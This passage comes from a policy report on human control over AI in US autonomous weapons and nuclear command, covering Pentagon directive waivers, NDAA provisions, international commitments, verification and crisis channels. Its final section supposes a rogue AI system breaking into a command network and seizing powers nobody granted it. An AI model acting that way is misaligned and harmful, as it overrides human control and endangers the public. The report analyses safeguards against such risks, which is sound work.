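In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's senior reviews and the checks that belong to them. The general standard of human judgement is in a separate paragraph and still applies, but without a review, the senior officials no longer have to confirm that the weapon meets it. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), a reprint of an article by Michael Hirsh for Politico, interprets the waiver more broadly, as allowing humans to remove themselves from the loop.

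Outsiders have had little way to tell how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found that no weapon was known to have gone through a review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or the reviews were secret.

Congress has since demanded more information through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets much of American military policy. Basumallik and colleagues trace three steps:

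- The act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver.
- The act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons for it and its expected duration.

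The notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to notify Congress again if a waiver lasts longer than expected. The rules also require notice only after a waiver is in force, so they do not prevent one.

### Pressure to rewrite the directive

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited what adversaries could now do and lessons from the war with Iran. One example was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. Senator Joni Ernst noted at the same hearing that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to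 $55 billion in a year.

On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

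Congress may set its own standard. The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would require procedures to identify the human commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an autonomous system's use of force. Basumallik and colleagues describe the Senate committee's version as much more detailed, but it keeps the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement and leaves the future of the waiver unclear. On 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still pressing for robust limits in the final act.

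Civil agencies have similar escape clauses. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive the department's AI rules, including its list of prohibited uses, where other law and government-wide policy allow. The department still bars officials from relying solely on AI outputs to make an arrest or refuse a benefit.

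### American law on AI in nuclear command

Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The policy covers how weapon systems function, how crews validate communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions".

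The section also encourages the use of AI in early warning and strategic communications, as long as the technology does not make the most critical forces easier to compromise. It contains no penalty, deadline or reporting duty, and makes no office responsible for compliance. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls the section the first American policy on AI in nuclear command. Encode is a campaign group that helped draft the section and has an interest in presenting it as an achievement.

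Nine months later Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, told Hirsh that "as far as we can tell" the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how AI should be used in nuclear command. That statement is too broad if guidance includes an act of Congress or the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

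Wolfsthal's narrower point about internal instructions looks sound. An engineer who wants to install a language model in a warning centre would learn from section 1638 that the model must not weaken safeguards, but not which uses are acceptable, which tests the model must pass or who can approve it. Directive 3000.09 does not mention nuclear weapons and would not cover the model, because the model is not a weapon. Secret rules may exist. The Pentagon did not answer Hirsh's questions, and an unnamed official said only that the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons.

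As Basumallik and colleagues describe them, the main AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 act do little to fill this gap. One requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but defines "major" as having at least 500 users a year. A tool that helps a dozen officers prepare nuclear options could fall below that threshold. The act also required the Pentagon to set up a committee by April 2026 to plan for very advanced AI, including safeguards for human decision-making. By 30 June, no public document showed that it had done so. The committee must report by the end of January 2027.

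### Promises between nuclear-armed states

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As Shanahan notes, they promised to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The joint paper does not mention AI, but the word "informing" extends the promise to some of the steps before a leader decides. Britain separately promised that year to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI.

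The United States then tried to spread this wording internationally but partly retreated. Shanahan reports that an early draft of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy contained almost the same sentence, but the published version has no reference to nuclear weapons.

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, and it was not legally binding. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats it as the same policy as section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA. But the leaders mentioned only the decision, whereas section 1638 refers to human action in carrying it out.

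China had earlier avoided such promises. At a military AI summit in Seoul in September 2024, it declined to endorse a declaration that included the broader "informing and executing" language. It may have accepted the shorter wording two months later because it objected to the broader commitment, or only because it preferred to deal with Washington directly.

Russia has made no comparable joint statement with the United States. Under its published nuclear doctrine, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, and it has kept the Perimeter system, in which leaders delegate authority in advance. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic lists Russia, China, the United States and Britain among the countries that have resisted negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons since talks began in 2014.

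In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which calls for continued human control and oversight. About 115 countries voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. The United States probably wasn't opposing human control itself, since it had already promised this in broader terms than it agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping. It could still have objected to outsiders setting rules for secret systems, or to treating every use of AI in nuclear command as a danger.

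| Text | Who is bound | What must stay human | Legally binding? | Can anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The Pentagon | Judgement over the use of force | Within the Pentagon; it can waive reviews | Congress, partly, through reports and notices |
| Section 1638 (fiscal 2025) | The US government | Execution of a president's nuclear decision | A statement of policy in law, with no penalty | Congress can ask, but the section sets no procedure |
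| US, British and French paper (2022) | The three governments | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | No | No |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | The United States and China, politically | The decision | No | No |
| UN resolution (2025) | Nobody; it is addressed to nuclear-armed states | Control and oversight of nuclear command | No | No |

### Keeping the promise to the letter

Suppose a state has promised that a human will always decide whether to launch. Its software discards most of its sensor readings, combines the rest into a warning of 40 incoming missiles and rates the warning 96% certain. It shows the president only two of the 12 prepared strike options and estimates that he has five minutes to decide. It also ranks his incoming calls and puts one from the enemy's leader near the bottom. The president chooses the smaller strike, and the launch officers check his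 order and turn their keys.

The state has kept to the Biden–Xi wording, since a human made the decision. It has also met section 1638's requirement for positive human action, because officers turned the keys. The 2022 paper sets a stricter standard, but the state could reply that a duty officer approved the warning before it reached the president. None of the texts addresses whether that officer had enough time or any information from outside the software. The experiments on human oversight suggest that, without these, approval may be a weak safeguard.

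Adam Lowther, an American deterrence specialist quoted in Hirsh's article, wants presidents to work through scenarios in advance and have a system carry out their choices automatically if it loses contact with them. This plan arguably fits the Biden–Xi statement, because a president would still have made the decision, perhaps years earlier. It is much harder to reconcile with section 1638, because no human would act at the moment of launch.

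### Can anyone check?

Arms control has usually depended on things inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so the inspectors measured the neutrons coming from their warheads. There is no equivalent measurement for AI, because the methods researchers use to examine a model's internals do not yet produce conclusions that experts would generally accept as proof.

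Even a perfect inspection of software would not stay valid for long, because engineers can replace it minutes after the inspectors leave. It is also likely that no government would allow one, because a rival who studied a country's warning software could learn which signals it ignores and use that knowledge to hide an attack or fake one.

States could more easily show each other the last step, in which a crew carries out a launch order. Visiting officers could watch a crew receive a practice order, compare codes and turn two keys, without seeing the codes. But this would verify only that humans execute the order, which few governments dispute, and would not show how AI had shaped the advice behind it.

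Fujimoto and Benz therefore suspect it may be too early for formal AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Specialists who met at the Federation of American Scientists in February 2026 reached a similar view. They also doubted that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would work, partly because private companies lead AI development, while governments led nuclear weapons development.

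### The argument over stronger rules

Supporters of stronger rules can point to the example of the president with 40 missiles on his screen, whose government would have broken few if any of its promises. Shanahan adds that suspicion alone can be dangerous, because a state that believes a rival has automated part of its nuclear decision-making may prepare to strike earlier. A clear public commitment therefore has some value even if nobody can fully verify it. He also expects that without agreements or established norms, states will become more likely to put AI directly into nuclear command.

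Domestic rules avoid much of the verification problem. American auditors and congressional staff with security clearances could inspect systems that no Chinese official would see. A statute would also last longer than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite, and would give officers firmer grounds for objecting to a piece of software. The Federation's list of options includes explicit limits on AI in launch-related functions and a special testing regime for nuclear-related systems.

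Opponents reply that a state that keeps an unverifiable promise may lose to one that cheats. Lowther argues that no president could understand a modern attack quickly enough without AI, and that the United States will become the weakest of the three main nuclear powers within a decade unless it changes dramatically. Strict laws can also go out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could make detailed rules expire after one or two years so that it has to reconsider them. A broad ban might also block uses that reduce risk, such as software that spots faults in warning equipment.

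The argument from military advantage is much stronger for some weapons than for others. When an interceptor has 90 seconds to hit a missile, officials have no time to deliberate as a group, and a mistaken shot would usually do limited harm. But a country whose submarines can survive an attack gains little from deciding faster on a nuclear launch. Governments could therefore permit autonomy in missile defence while requiring that a leader considering a nuclear launch also receive an assessment prepared without AI. That requirement would take some time and staff and do little to reassure a rival, but a country's own auditors could check that it was followed.

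### Channels for a crisis

A government that cannot inspect a rival's systems can still ask about them if it has a contact on the other side. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours. The hotline that opened the next year carried typed messages, originally encrypted with one-time keys, so they were harder to forge than a telephone call.

The newest channel is for AI incidents. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it and China would set up the channel and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, and the channel is not publicly known to have been used in an incident. The players in RAND's exercises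 wanted a link to Beijing set up before a crisis, and this channel could become one.

A crisis channel between governments works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In an AI emergency, a leader who answered would also have to believe that the caller was genuine and that a rogue system, rather than the caller's own forces, was responsible. Officials could at least agree beforehand on codes, the technical evidence each side would share, and who has authority to speak.

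### Rogue AI and compromised command

The international commitments deal with governments deliberately delegating decisions to machines. If an AI system broke into a command network and took a power nobody had given it, the government would still have kept its commitment. The same is true if a foreign intruder altered the warning data and deceived the president into ordering a strike himself.

Some domestic rules come closer to addressing AI-enabled disruption. Directive 3000.09 lists cyberattacks, jamming and tampering by suppliers among the causes of weapon failure, and requires protection against interference by unauthorised parties. It also requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour. These duties are useful, but they apply to weapons, not to an AI agent with a login to headquarters systems. Section 1638 covers how orders are checked, but only as a limit on America's own use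 of AI.

Newer measures address the software that supports weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires a security framework for military AI that covers insider threats, poisoned training data and deliberate tampering. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. None of these measures specifies who may give orders while a command system is suspected of being compromised.

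Perhaps the most relevant international text is a 1971 agreement that committed the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applies whatever the cause of the interference, so it would presumably cover a rogue AI as well as a human saboteur. The agreement is binding and has no expiry date, but China is not a party.

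New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had also barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance. States could replace and extend that rule by promising not to break into one another's nuclear command systems. Such a promise would be as hard to verify as the others, since spies value secret access and victims may not notice it. It also would not bind a rogue AI. But it might remove one innocent explanation for an intrusion into a nuclear network, which would make the intrusion more alarming if discovered.
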